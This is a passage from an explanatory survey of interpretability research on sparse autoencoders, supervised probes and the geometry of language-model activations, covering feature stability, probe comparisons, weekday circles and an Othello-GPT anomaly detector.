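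The unstable features of one run together occupied much the same region of activation space as those of another, so they are not simply noise. That region had fewer effective dimensions than the one occupied by the stable features. A test on artificial data suggests how this could happen. Of 100 true features in 32 dimensions, the researchers put 20 in a single plane. The SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run. They also found the plane, but they divided it up differently each time, and a given direction in it recurred in only about a quarter of runs. The choice of axes within the plane was arbitrary, as with the rotated pair of quantities above. The test doesn't prove that every unstable feature in GPT-2 has the same cause.

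An unstable feature could be an artefact of one run, one arbitrary axis of a real structure, or a real but rare variable that only some runs found. Its instability doesn't show that the model lacks the variable. This is a problem when searching for unanticipated variables, because the most interesting ones may well be rare.

A stable feature is better supported than an unstable one. Its recurrence shows that the activations and the training objective together determine the direction, but not that the direction is one variable, since a merged "blue square" entry would also recur in every run. Such merging may be part of why L1 SAEs are so consistent. The usual matching threshold of 0.7 would count the merged direction in the example as a match for either "blue" or "square", because its cosine with each is 0.71. Stability also doesn't show that the model uses a given feature, though the deletion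 experiment is evidence that the stable features matter as a group.

### Changing the size of the dictionary

A researcher also has to choose the dictionary's size, and no theory determines it. Leask and colleagues compared SAEs on GPT-2 with between 768 and 98,304 entries. They inserted features from a larger SAE into a smaller one and checked whether the reconstruction improved. Features with no close match in the smaller dictionary, such as one for the phrase "make sure", tended to improve it, so the smaller SAE had missed some information. Features with a close match tended to make the reconstruction worse, because the combined dictionary counted the same information twice.

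Leask and colleagues also trained a second SAE on the 49,152 directions of a large SAE, treating each direction as a data point. The second SAE had 2,304 entries, with about four active at a time, and explained 55% of the variance. It broke down the feature for Albert Einstein into entries for science, famous people, Germany and words starting with E, among others. When a language model was shown the descriptions of a feature's parts, it picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. They conclude that small dictionaries are incomplete, that the entries of large ones are often compounds, and that researchers should choose a size to suit the task.

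Peng and colleagues are more optimistic. They trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 entries on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one list of numbers. About 70% of the directions in the SAE with 4,096 entries had a match in every larger one. Between SAEs trained on different collections of text, 26% to 59% of directions matched, compared with a median of 1% for principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the directions of greatest variance. Some general features split into narrower ones at medium sizes but came back at the largest. For instance, a feature for text beginning with "a" was replaced by features for "ab", "ap" and "as", then reappeared alongside them.

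The two results may be compatible. Peng and colleagues let the number of active entries rise from 32 to 128 as the dictionary grew, and the temporary loss of general features disappeared when they gave the smaller SAEs more active entries too. In the SAEs that Leask and colleagues used, the average number of active entries stayed near 43 in dictionaries of 3,072 entries or more, so the larger SAEs may have had to use compounds. Nobody has shown that allowing more active entries would also recover general features inside a chatbot, whose activations change from token to token and layer to layer.

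### What the dictionary leaves out

Even if every run found the same dictionary, it would describe only the part of the activation it reconstructs. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) studied the remainder, x − x̂, in SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. A linear function of the activation predicted between 15% and 72% of the remainder's variance, depending on the SAE, so the remainder is not purely random noise. Some of this predictable part probably consists of features that a larger dictionary would learn.

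The rest of the SAE error stayed roughly constant in the middle layers, for a given level of sparsity, even when the dictionaries grew by orders of magnitude. If the trend continues, widening SAEs will not remove it. A new SAE trained on this part alone reconstructed it poorly and gave features that were harder to interpret. This part still hurt the model's predictions in proportion to its size. *What is the functional role of SAE errors*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes a related experiment on how Gemma 2 2B makes a verb agree with its subject. Deleting the SAE errors destroyed the model's performance on the task, and restoring a small group of features in later layers repaired it. The errors apparently carried information that those features depended on, so a variable can be missing from every list of features and still affect what the model does.

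### A network that has learned nothing

The opposite mistake is to find meaning where there is none. Researchers often use automatic interpretation, in which a language model describes a feature and then tries to predict from the description where the feature is active. A good score on this test does not prove that the feature represents a real concept. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap et al., 2025) reports that SAEs trained on transformers with random weights also produced plausible interpretations.

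Gerasimov and colleagues ran the same kind of control on GPT-2 and again found high interpretation scores for the random network. One reason may be that a random network still carries information about which token it received, and a feature that responds to one token is easy to describe. A description that fits a feature's examples is therefore weak evidence on its own that the network learned the concept in training. Recurrence across seeds did distinguish the trained network from the random one. With random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply and most features were unstable. The board reconstruction scores for Othello also distinguished trained networks from random ones.

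### Attempts to make dictionaries more stable

The type of SAE affects stability, usually at some cost. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several types on the same layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 entries:

| SAE type | Active features | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 10% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 88% | 72% | 3% |
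| JumpReLU | 58 | 88% | 62% | 3% |

A JumpReLU SAE learns a separate threshold for each entry. HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work at several levels of sparsity, so its few strongest features must reconstruct the activation reasonably well without the others. Matryoshka SAEs apply a similar idea to dictionary size by training a series of nested dictionaries, each of which has to reconstruct the activation by itself. This should protect general features from absorption, because the smaller dictionaries cannot rely on the specific entries in the larger ones. Archetypal SAEs, which Fel and colleagues developed for vision models, anchor each entry to representative points in the data, so the entries depend less on the random seed.

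Another remedy is to combine runs. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 that recurred most often and trained the result briefly. The new dictionary was more stable and explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one. The drawback for discovery is that this method discards features that appeared in only one run. None of these methods can separate two variables that always occur together in the data.

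### Are the neurons already readable?

All of this instability comes from training a second network to interpret the first. The original network's neurons are the same every time someone examines them. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argues that researchers should go back to studying those neurons. Cammarata helped produce some of the early evidence that neurons respond to unrelated things, and now thinks the field misread it.

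In a well-known example from InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, a car detector seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons. Researchers took this for superposition, with the network storing "car" across unrelated neurons so that later ones could recover it. Cammarata reports that no later neuron uses that combination. He blames flaws in the architecture and weak tools for InceptionV1's illegible last layer. After ordinary improvements to the design, with no change in size or training data, he found 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret.

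For language models, he gives a preliminary estimate from Qwen3-32B, an open model. He counts the positive and negative sides of each neuron separately. About 90% of these sides have one main function, another 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. He attributes most of the remaining mixtures to what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron starts responding to neighbouring meanings during training. For example, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself".

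Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) provide some independent support in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They found that MLP neurons give as sparse a set of features as SAEs do, and used them to trace how a model reaches an output. Others still see superposition as an obstacle. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) examine connections that arise only because unrelated features share the same space, and regard them as a central difficulty for understanding a whole model.

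Cammarata's percentages are hard to weigh because, as he says, they depend on how one treats weak activations and on what counts as one thing. They also measure whether a person or a tool can describe a neuron, and random transformers can pass that kind of test, so the same audit of an untrained Qwen would be a useful control. His observations of neurons developing during training are better evidence that the meanings are learned.

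The work on Othello-GPT suggests that both approaches are useful. Nanda got the idea of "mine" and "theirs" from a single neuron, but the variables were directions in the residual stream, which has no neurons.

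## Sparse autoencoders against supervised probes

Another way to evaluate an SAE is to test whether it beats a simpler tool at a practical task. Three teams published large comparisons of this kind in 2025, and all three found that simpler tools did better. Each comparison started from concepts that somebody had already named.

### 113 classification tasks

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a headline ran on the front page. They ran each text through Gemma 2 9B and took the activation at the last token. They trained five baseline methods, including an ordinary linear probe, directly on these activations. For the SAE probe, they picked the 16 or 128 SAE features whose average strength differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples, and fitted a linear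 classifier to them.

With so many methods and settings, some SAE probe will win on some task by luck. To guard against this, Kantamneni and colleagues simulated a practitioner who picks whichever method does best on validation data and then uses it on new data, both with and without SAE probes among the options. When training data was plentiful, the practitioner chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and having SAE probes available slightly lowered the average score.

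The team expected SAEs to help more in difficult conditions, because a classifier built from a few meaningful features should be less likely to fit noise. They cut the training set to as few as two examples, made one of the two answers as rare as 5%, and flipped up to half of the labels. SAE probes gave no advantage on average in any of these conditions.

Sparse autoencoders did worse than the linear probe when the test texts differed from the training texts. In a task to detect the phrase "living room", a feature described as "mentions of living rooms" had an AUROC of 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 on French translations. The feature detected the English expression rather than the idea of a living room, so it was not active on the French phrase at all.

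Researchers at Anthropic had earlier reported a slight advantage for SAE probes that use each feature's highest strength anywhere in the text. Kantamneni and colleagues tried this, and the share of tasks on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. They then let the baseline use the whole text too, with a probe that learns which tokens to attend to, and the share fell to 8.7%. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* acknowledges that the team's own first results had also been more favourable to SAEs.

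### Detecting and steering 500 concepts

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested steering as well as detection in *AxBench*. To steer a model, they changed its activations along a concept's direction while it answered an unrelated instruction. A language model then gave the answer 0 to 2 points each for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so an answer that gets zero on any of them gets zero overall.

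They tested 500 concepts at each of two layers in two sizes of Gemma 2. The concepts came from the published descriptions of SAE features, so the SAE had a feature that supposedly matched each one. For each concept, a language model wrote 144 training examples and a harder test set, which included texts using a related word in a different sense. One of the simplest methods, difference in means, needs only a subtraction:

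w = (average activation with the concept) − (average activation without it)

The detection score for a new activation x is then x · w. Averaged over the four layers, the results were:

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Prompting a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE, feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
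| Counting words | 0.914 | not tested |
| SAE, feature chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Fine-tuning (LoRA) | not tested | 0.615 |

LoRA is a cheap form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights.

The two SAE rows use the same dictionaries. For the lower one, Wu and colleagues chose the feature whose description named the concept. For the higher one, they used the training examples to find the feature that best detected the concept. The dictionary therefore often contained a much better detector than the feature with the right description. Wu and colleagues accept that the SAE's poor score is partly due to the descriptions, which tend to mention single tokens and miss broader ideas. In an extreme example from Kantamneni and colleagues, a feature identified Italian items with an AUROC of 0.989, but its description was "names of researchers and scientific authors".

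The linear probe was among the best detectors, but the steering column shows that it steered worse than the SAE. Choosing an SAE feature for its detection accuracy did not improve steering either. A direction can therefore be evidence that the model represents a variable without being a good way to change the model's behavior.

### Harmful intent

In a 2025 post, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind described training probes to detect a concept that matters for safety, whether a user is asking for help with something harmful. They trained the probes on about 4,000 prompts to Gemma 2 9B. Some of the harmful prompts included a jailbreak, text designed to get round a model's refusals. Some of the harmless ones looked harmful, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous question. The final test used other datasets, with jailbreaks and disguises that had not appeared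 in training.

The linear probe scored 0.999 on this test. No single SAE feature could fit the training data. A combination of about 20 features could, but it did clearly worse than the linear probe on the new prompts. The team had expected it to do better, reasoning that a few meaningful features would be less likely to pick up accidental patterns. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

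### Why a reconstruction cannot add information

Part of the SAE's handicap follows from how it works. It computes its features f(x) from the activation x, and its reconstruction x̂ from the features, without looking at the text again. For any concept c,

I(c; x̂) ≤ I(c; f(x)) ≤ I(c; x)

Here I denotes mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Each step can lose information about the concept but cannot add any.

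The three-entry dictionary from the earlier example shows how the loss happens. Suppose only one entry may be active, and the encoder measures how far the activation points along each entry. The activations (1.2, 1.6) and (1.6, 1.3) both point furthest along (0.6, 0.8), with a strength of 2, so the SAE reconstructs both as (1.2, 1.6). If one came from a harmful prompt and the other from a harmless one, a probe could tell them apart using the original activations but not the reconstructions.

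Smith and colleagues measured this loss by training the same kind of linear probe on activations and on reconstructions. On new examples from the training datasets, the probes trained on reconstructions scored only about 0.002 lower in AUROC. On the unfamiliar prompts they scored 0.048 lower, or 0.039 lower when the SAE was trained further on chat data. Most of what the SAE discarded was information that the probe needed to generalise.

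The inequality limits the best possible classifier, so it does not prove that SAE probes must do worse in practice. The performance of a simple probe trained on a few examples also depends on how the information is represented. In Othello-GPT, the activations contained the colour of every disc, but a linear probe could not recover it until Nanda and colleagues changed the labels. An SAE could similarly make a concept easier to detect without adding any information. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore had good reason to look for such a benefit, and their experiments showed that it was rare.

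### DeepMind changes direction

Smith and colleagues announced that they would give fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority, citing their own failures and similar ones by other teams. They thought the field had probably invested too much in SAEs, but they planned to keep using them as one tool among several.

Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, disputed what the probing test had shown. He argued that even an SAE that broke activations down perfectly might not produce better classifiers, because the test measures whether a classifier generalises better when it relies on only a few concepts. Nanda, a co-author of the post, replied that he would have been happy with a score slightly below the linear probe's. The large gap suggested to him that the SAE had not found the right concepts, or that harmful intent was not a real concept for the model. A commenter on the post suggested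 that the SAE may have found a concept of the model's own that resembles harmful intent without matching the human label exactly. In that case, a better test would be whether the SAE's features predict the model's behaviour, such as whether it refuses.

In December 2025 the DeepMind team went further and announced, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a move away from reverse-engineering whole networks and towards problems that bear directly on the safety of advanced AI. Researchers would measure progress on proxy tasks, which are concrete tests that stand in for a larger goal. The team had spent much of 2024 improving the trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity in SAEs, and now thought it would have learned more, sooner, from proxy tasks. One commenter objected that nobody can identify the practical use of a major scientific breakthrough in advance.

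### Better results with labelled features

The AxBench result depends partly on how researchers choose and describe features. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, labelled features with topic tags, such as "baseball", that people had put on posts in 11 Stack Exchange forums. They matched each feature to the tags of the posts in which it was often active, kept up to 50 of the best matches per forum, and used those features to steer Gemma 2 9B. On several forums, the overall score was about the same as LoRA's in AxBench, but prompting still did better.

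Jørgensen and Hansen also found that their method worked almost as well without the step that checked a feature's effect on the model's output. In their experiments, then, features that matched a topic well usually also affected what the model wrote about.

Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the concepts that the SAE had captured best, so their comparison does not cover the same range of concepts as AxBench. A concept that someone needs to steer towards may not be among those they kept. The method also needs labelled examples, which removes an SAE's main advantage over a probe.

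### Concepts as inputs and as outputs

Peng and colleagues argue that these comparisons provide little evidence about discovery, because detection and steering both start from a known concept. A discovery method has to find the concept, such as one that predicts clicks on a headline or one that is active while a model plans a rhyme.

They add that an unreliable feature is less of a problem for discovery than for detection. Suppose a feature for surprise is active on only half of all surprising headlines. It would miss the other half if used as a detector, but researchers can still get the idea of studying surprise from its description. They can then label every headline for surprise and check the link with clicks without using the feature again.

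The negative studies contain some evidence for this view. While preparing their data, Smith and colleagues noticed that a question-mark feature separated harmless prompts from harmful ones, because only the harmless set contained questions. They removed this difference before running the comparison, which probably helped the linear probe too. Kantamneni and colleagues found a punctuation feature that distinguished human from AI-written text with an AUROC of 0.82. In that dataset, AI texts more often ended in a full stop, and human texts more often ended in a space. They also found a feature for ungrammatical sentences whose activations did not match many of the labels in CoLA, a standard grammar dataset. When three language models labeled 1,000 of the sentences, their majority vote differed from the CoLA label 25% of the time.

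But Kantamneni and colleagues reproduced both discoveries without an SAE. They ran the ordinary linear probe for AI-written text over 2.8 million tokens of general text and saw that it responded most to punctuation. On CoLA, a linear probe also picked out mislabelled sentences. A supervised probe can therefore reveal a variable nobody had anticipated, if someone checks what it responds to. However, it blends everything that predicts the label into one direction, while an SAE can separate several causes.

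### Generating hypotheses from text

The main positive evidence comes from Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*. Their method, HypotheSAEs, starts with a collection of texts and an outcome for each one, such as headlines with their click rates or speeches in the US Congress with the speaker's party. It has three steps:

1. Turn each text into an embedding and train an SAE on the embeddings.
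2. Use a statistical model to select the features that best predict the outcome.
3. Describe each selected feature by automatic interpretation, contrasting texts that strongly activate it with texts that do not.

Each description becomes a hypothesis, for example that headlines that mention being surprised or shocked get more clicks. For restaurant reviews, the method proposed that those mentioning food safety tend to have lower ratings.

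Movva and colleagues compared HypotheSAEs with several baselines. One selected numbers directly from the embedding, which tests whether the SAE helps. Others asked a language model for hypotheses, grouped texts by topic, or looked for predictive words and phrases. *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* reports an F1 score at least 0.06 higher than those of the baselines on artificial datasets with known answers. On real data, the method produced more statistically significant hypotheses, and human raters found them more helpful.

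These experiments show that an SAE can find useful patterns in text, but not that it can find the variables a chatbot uses. The embedding model has to represent surprise in some form for the method to work, but the hypothesis is about people who click on headlines, and the test uses their clicks. The same limit applies when researchers use SAEs on what models write. *Towards data-centric interpretability with sparse autoencoders* reports that Grok 4, a chatbot from xAI, states its assumptions more carefully than other leading models. This finding is about the model's behaviour, and readers can check it without examining the model's internals.

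### Does the distinction hold up?

An SAE might be useful for finding unknown concepts even if it does worse than a probe on known ones, but its poor results on known concepts still matter because they can serve as test cases for unknown ones. If researchers looking for harmful intent can't find a good feature for it in the dictionary, someone who had never thought of harmful intent wouldn't have found it there either. Checking a hypothesis against new labels will catch a false discovery, but it cannot reveal a concept that the dictionary left out.

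The lower SAE score in AxBench may be more relevant to someone exploring a chatbot, because the higher score depended on labelled examples of the concept, which an explorer does not have. Without them, an explorer has to rely on feature descriptions, and might pass over the Italian feature because it seems to be about researchers. HypotheSAEs partly avoids this problem because the clicks or party labels show which features deserve attention, but a search for any surprising variable inside a model has no such guide.

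A fair test of SAEs as a discovery tool should also compare them with strong alternatives. Language models can now suggest concepts, and in the exchange with Marks, one participant doubted that SAEs were better at generating hypotheses than methods that need no access to a model's internals. Sengupta, Marini and colleagues (2026) tested one such method, ExperiGen, in *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation*. One language-model agent proposes a hypothesis, and another chooses the variables to measure, runs the statistics and reports the results so that the first can revise its hypothesis. ExperiGen found two to four times as many significant hypotheses as earlier methods, including HypotheSAEs, and its hypotheses were 7 to 17 percentage points more predictive. Data scientists who reviewed the results put its false discovery rate below 5%, compared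 with 20% to 25% for earlier methods.

One false discovery came from the speeches in Congress, where earlier methods had proposed that the phrase "I ask unanimous consent" marks a Republican speaker. Sengupta and colleagues found that the phrase was associated with the majority party, and that its association with Republicans reversed in other sessions. It had looked like a good predictor because the data were unbalanced.

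This seriously challenges the claim that SAEs have a special advantage in discovery. But ExperiGen differs from HypotheSAEs both in getting its ideas from a language model and in repeatedly testing and revising them. Researchers could put SAE features through the same tests. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) takes a step in that direction by letting researchers control for other variables when they select features. One such variable could be which party held the majority.

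The two sources of ideas probably also miss different things. ExperiGen starts with plausible ideas generated by a language model, although it prompts the model for ideas unlike those already found. Professors who reviewed 25 of its hypotheses about online persuasion rated 88% of them moderately or strongly novel. An SAE can isolate a pattern that nobody would think to propose, but only if the pattern is in its dictionary.

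Neither study settles the question for a chatbot's internal variables. To settle it, researchers would train a probe on the chatbot's activations for each concept that a language model proposes, then compare the probes with an SAE's features. They would need to count the variables that each method found and the other missed, then test which of those affect what the chatbot does.

### Discover, then measure

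Researchers can use the two tools together. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) uses SAEs to generate hypotheses, then checks them with formal statistical tests. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses SAE features to find signs of AI-written text, then builds classifiers from them.

The same approach in a chatbot would start with an SAE feature that seems to track something unexpected, such as the user's first language. Researchers would define the variable in writing and label new conversations without looking at the feature. They would then train a linear probe on the original activations. The probe could use information that the SAE discarded, and the labelled examples can cover cases that the feature misses, such as the French for "living room" or the word "short" in the earlier example of absorption. The new conversations should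 differ in topic and style from those that suggested the idea, and a classifier given only the text should serve as a baseline. To find out whether the chatbot uses the variable, researchers would still have to change the activations and check how its responses change.

The labels are the weak point of this procedure, because if the description of the SAE feature is wrong, researchers will measure the wrong variable. They can check the description by comparing the finished probe with the original feature. Where the two disagree, the feature may have a gap or the description may be mistaken. If nobody can describe what the feature responds to, researchers can't label examples for a probe and have to study the feature itself.

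## Clustering and geometry of activations

Researchers can also study the shape of a variable that nobody can describe. The distances and angles between activations don't depend on how anyone labels them, so researchers can search for groups, rings and curves first and then ask what varies along them. For example, if seven clusters form a ring, someone will probably guess that they represent the days of the week.

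### Circles in the dictionary

An SAE gives each feature a single direction, which suits a variable that varies only in strength. A position on a circle needs two coordinates. The SAE could rebuild every position from a few perpendicular entries, but most positions would need two active entries, and the sparsity penalty favours one. A large dictionary therefore tends to spread many entries around the circle. With ten evenly spaced entries, neighbours are 36 degrees apart and have a cosine of 0.81. The exact angles are arbitrary because a circle has no preferred directions. Peng and colleagues proved that an efficient dictionary is unique, but they had to assume that representations are sparse sums of single directions, which does not hold for a circle.

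Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, used this behaviour to search for circles and other multi-dimensional features:

1. Compute the cosine between every pair of dictionary directions and group the similar ones. The simplest version links any two directions above a threshold and treats each connected group as a cluster. Opposite sides of a circle end up in the same cluster because a chain of neighbours connects them.
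2. Rebuild each activation using only the features in one cluster, and skip inputs on which none of them is active.
3. Project the rebuilt points onto a few planes and test whether they form one two-dimensional feature or a combination of simpler ones.

A cluster can fail the test in two ways. Latitude and longitude take two dimensions, but they are roughly independent, so they count as two features. Breeds of dog may each have a direction of their own, with only one active at a time, so they count as a mixture of simpler features. Engels and colleagues measure the two cases as follows:

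S = lowest value, over all rotations of the plane, of I(a; b)
M = highest value, over all v and c, of P(|v · f + c| < 0.1 r)

Here f is a point in the plane, a and b are its coordinates after the rotation, and I is mutual information. S is low if some rotation makes the coordinates independent. M is the largest share of points that fit in a narrow strip, where r is the typical size of v · f + c. A circle has a high S because, under any rotation, knowing one coordinate leaves only two possible values for the other. It has a low M because no narrow strip contains many of the points.

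Engels and colleagues divided about 25,000 features from one layer of GPT-2 into 1,000 clusters and ranked them by S × (1 − M). Three clusters contained circles in calendar order. Days of the week ranked 9th, years of the twentieth century 15th and months 28th. But the researchers had already found these circles by looking through about 500 clusters by eye, and another way of combining the two measures ranked the months 105th. They also inspected about 2,000 clusters from Mistral 7B, a larger open model, and found days and months again but nothing else as clear. They don't know whether such features are rare, need more than two dimensions or are missed by the method.

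GPT-2's activations contain circles, but there is no sign that the model can calculate with them. It correctly completed 8 of 49 prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", about as many as it would by guessing. Mistral 7B got 31 right, and 125 of 144 similar questions about months. To test whether Mistral used its weekday circle, the researchers moved the activation to another day's position on the circle and replaced the rest of the activation with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the other day.

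The plane that clustering found at layer 8 also worked for these edits, though slightly less well at that layer than a plane from a probe trained with weekday labels. When the researchers applied both planes at layer 6, edits with the clustering plane still favored the new answer by 2.32 in the model's output scores, while edits with the probe's plane had almost no effect. In this case, the plane found without labels was more robust to the change of layer.

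### Seven days or a continuous ring?

Engels and colleagues noticed that "very early on Monday" shifted Mistral's activation for Monday towards Sunday, and "very late" shifted it towards Tuesday. This suggested that Mistral represents a variable nobody had probed for, a continuous position in the week, with times of day as points between the days.

In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested this idea, mainly on Llama 3.1 8B. They averaged the activations for each day of the week and fitted a smooth closed curve through the seven averages, as earlier researchers had done. Such a curve can pass through any seven points, whether or not the model uses the space between them.

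Clock times shifted the activation along the ring by at most 6.3 degrees, whereas neighbouring days were at least 44 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. The researchers then had the model complete sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the predicted time by less than 0.02 hours. Moving it the same distance along a direction that separated early from late, outside the weekday plane, changed the prediction by one to two hours. The model therefore represents and uses the time of day, but not through position on the ring.

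When the text was uncertain about the day, as in "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", activations moved towards the centre of the ring instead of around it, so they did not fill the gaps between days either. In text from the web, the surrounding words added a shared shift to the activations for all seven days. Once Gupta and colleagues subtracted this shift, seven separate clusters remained. They conclude that the model has seven discrete states, arranged like spokes.

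Their other evidence comes from steering an activation around the ring. At layer 2, the output changed little near each day and quickly between days. At layer 28, close to the output, the effect was smoother, which may be why earlier work found a continuous ring. Gupta and colleagues caution that low sensitivity to small changes is not yet established as a sign of a natural activation, and that a truly continuous concept such as colour might behave differently. They also cite Feucht and colleagues' finding that a model can represent a cyclic concept as a circle without using the circle in its calculations.

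Even the flat circle is a simplification. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) reports that the months also ripple up and down in a third dimension. A two-dimensional plot shows only the shape's projection onto the chosen plane.

### Dividing the space into independent parts

Clusters of SAE features can't reveal anything that the SAE missed. Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, avoid this problem by working directly on the activations. They start from the fact that many possibilities exclude each other. For example, the previous word can't be both "the" and "under". They argue that a network can store such alternatives in one small subspace, because the alternatives never occur together, and keep variables that do occur together in perpendicular subspaces. Each subspace would then represent a variable,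 and the position within it would give the variable's value.

Their method, neighbor distance minimization, has three steps:

1. Rotate the activations with a matrix R and cut the resulting list of numbers into small blocks of equal size.
2. Find each activation's nearest neighbour within each block, and adjust R to reduce the average distance between them.
3. Measure the mutual information between blocks from time to time, merge two blocks if it is too high, and continue until no pair exceeds the threshold.

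For N activations, the second step minimises

(1/N) × Σ_s Σ_n ‖h_n(s) − h_n*(s)‖

where h_n(s) is the part of activation n in block s, and n* is its nearest neighbour in that block. Suppose a three-dimensional space represents colour by three directions on the floor and size by two directions along the vertical axis. If one block contains the floor and the other the vertical axis, all the points in each block lie on a few lines, so their neighbours are close. A block that combines the vertical axis with half of the floor mixes colour with size. The points spread out over an area, and the distances grow.

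The method recovered the correct division in artificial data. However, its third step prevents it from separating variables that always occur together, such as "blue" and "square" in the earlier example.

Huang and Hahn tested their blocks in GPT-2 on five pieces of information that earlier research had traced through the model, such as the identity of the previous token. They replaced one block at a time with the same block from a text where that information differed. They measured how concentrated the effect was, from 0 if it was the same for every block to nearly 1 if it came from a single block. Their blocks averaged 0.71, compared with 0.56 for subspaces built by clustering SAE features and 0.21 for random ones. These results are for their best settings, and the clustered SAE features scored higher on two of the five tests under the basic version of the measure.

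A person still has to interpret the blocks. Huang and Hahn took an activation, searched about a million activations for the ones most similar to it within a single block, and read the texts they came from. For one occurrence of the word "a", four blocks seemed to represent the word itself, the word before it, its position in the text and the topic, which was licences and permissions. A block usually had the same meaning across texts.

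The most interesting result about belief comes from Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model. Huang and Hahn gave it texts which stated, for example, that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature, and then asked it to complete the same sentence. The model answered "Literature" about 60% of the time and otherwise "Physics". When they replaced one block of 256 numbers in its activations with values from a text about an invented person, for whom the model had no stored facts, it always repeated the claim it had been given. A separate block of 64 numbers mattered for copying the claim but not for recalling the stored fact. Huang and Hahn chose to test copying against recall, but the division into blocks came from the activations alone.

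The smallest blocks contained 32 numbers, so a simple variable such as sentiment could be hidden inside a larger one. Huang and Hahn could not interpret some of the small blocks. They suggest the rotation may need more training, the true subspaces may not be perpendicular, or some of the model's variables may be too abstract to recognise from example texts.

### A shape predicted by theory

Sometimes researchers can calculate a shape before looking for it. A hidden Markov process moves between states that an observer cannot see and produces a symbol at each step. An observer who knows the rules can assign a probability to each state and update the probabilities after each symbol x:

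new b = b T(x) / (sum of the entries of b T(x))

Here b is the list of probabilities, and T(x) gives the chance of producing x and moving from each state to each state, including itself. Suppose there are three states, A, B and C. Each produces its own letter 80% of the time and each of the other two letters 10% of the time. The process then stays in the same state with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the others with probability 0.05. An observer who starts out considering the three states equally likely and sees the letter "a" should give A a probability of 0.73 of being the next state, and B and C 0.135 each.

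Three probabilities that add up to one correspond to a point in a triangle, which is a simple example of a simplex. If these are the probabilities of a process's three hidden states given the symbols seen so far, each sequence of symbols leads to a point, and for some processes the points form a fractal. Engels and colleagues describe work by Shai and colleagues, who predicted and then confirmed that a transformer trained on such a process would have this structure in its activations. The transformer was trained only on the symbols, but its residual stream contained the correct Bayesian belief about the hidden state.

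This was only partly a discovery, because Shai and colleagues knew the process, calculated the correct beliefs from it and used regression to fit a linear map from the activations to those beliefs. Such a regression is a probe whose labels are probabilities. The surprise was that the whole fractal was in the activations, although nobody had trained the network to represent it. The same calculation is impossible for a chatbot because nobody knows the hidden process behind ordinary text. Engels and colleagues looked for traces of belief states in GPT-2. In two of their highest-ranked clusters, for the tokens "such" and "B", the points seemed to group partly by which token came next, a pattern the researchers regard as weak support at most.

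### Detecting an illegal move from its step length

Activations also trace a path as a text or game goes on. Cao and colleagues tested whether the length of each step along this path could reveal illegal moves in Othello-GPT. If z_t is the activation at move t, the step length and its standardised form are

d_t = ‖z_t − z_(t−1)‖
g_t = −(d_t − μ_t) / σ_t

where μ_t and σ_t are the average and standard deviation of the step length at that move over a set of legal games. The minus sign gives unusually short steps a high score. The detector then compares the four values of g that start at move t with the four before it:

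S_t = √2 × (average of g_t to g_(t+3) − average of g_(t−4) to g_(t−1))

To test the detector, Cao and colleagues replaced one move in legal games with either an illegal move or a different legal one. The detector distinguished the two with an AUROC of about 0.68 when it used raw activations. Measuring steps between lists of SAE feature strengths instead raised this to about 0.75 with the best of eight SAEs, a gated one. A linear probe trained on labelled moves scored 0.94. At the threshold that best balanced the two kinds of error, the detector on raw activations caught 66% of illegal moves but also flagged 32% of legal ones.

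A high score indicates that something may be wrong with a move but does not identify the rule it breaks. The detector did better on moves to an empty square that trapped no discs (0.76) than on moves to an occupied square (0.60), but a person could not tell from the score which had occurred. The detector also depends on some human knowledge, because someone had to supply legal games for the baseline and decide that short steps, not long ones, should count as suspicious. Cao and colleagues have not tested whether changing the step length affects the network's play.

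### Looking for truth without labels

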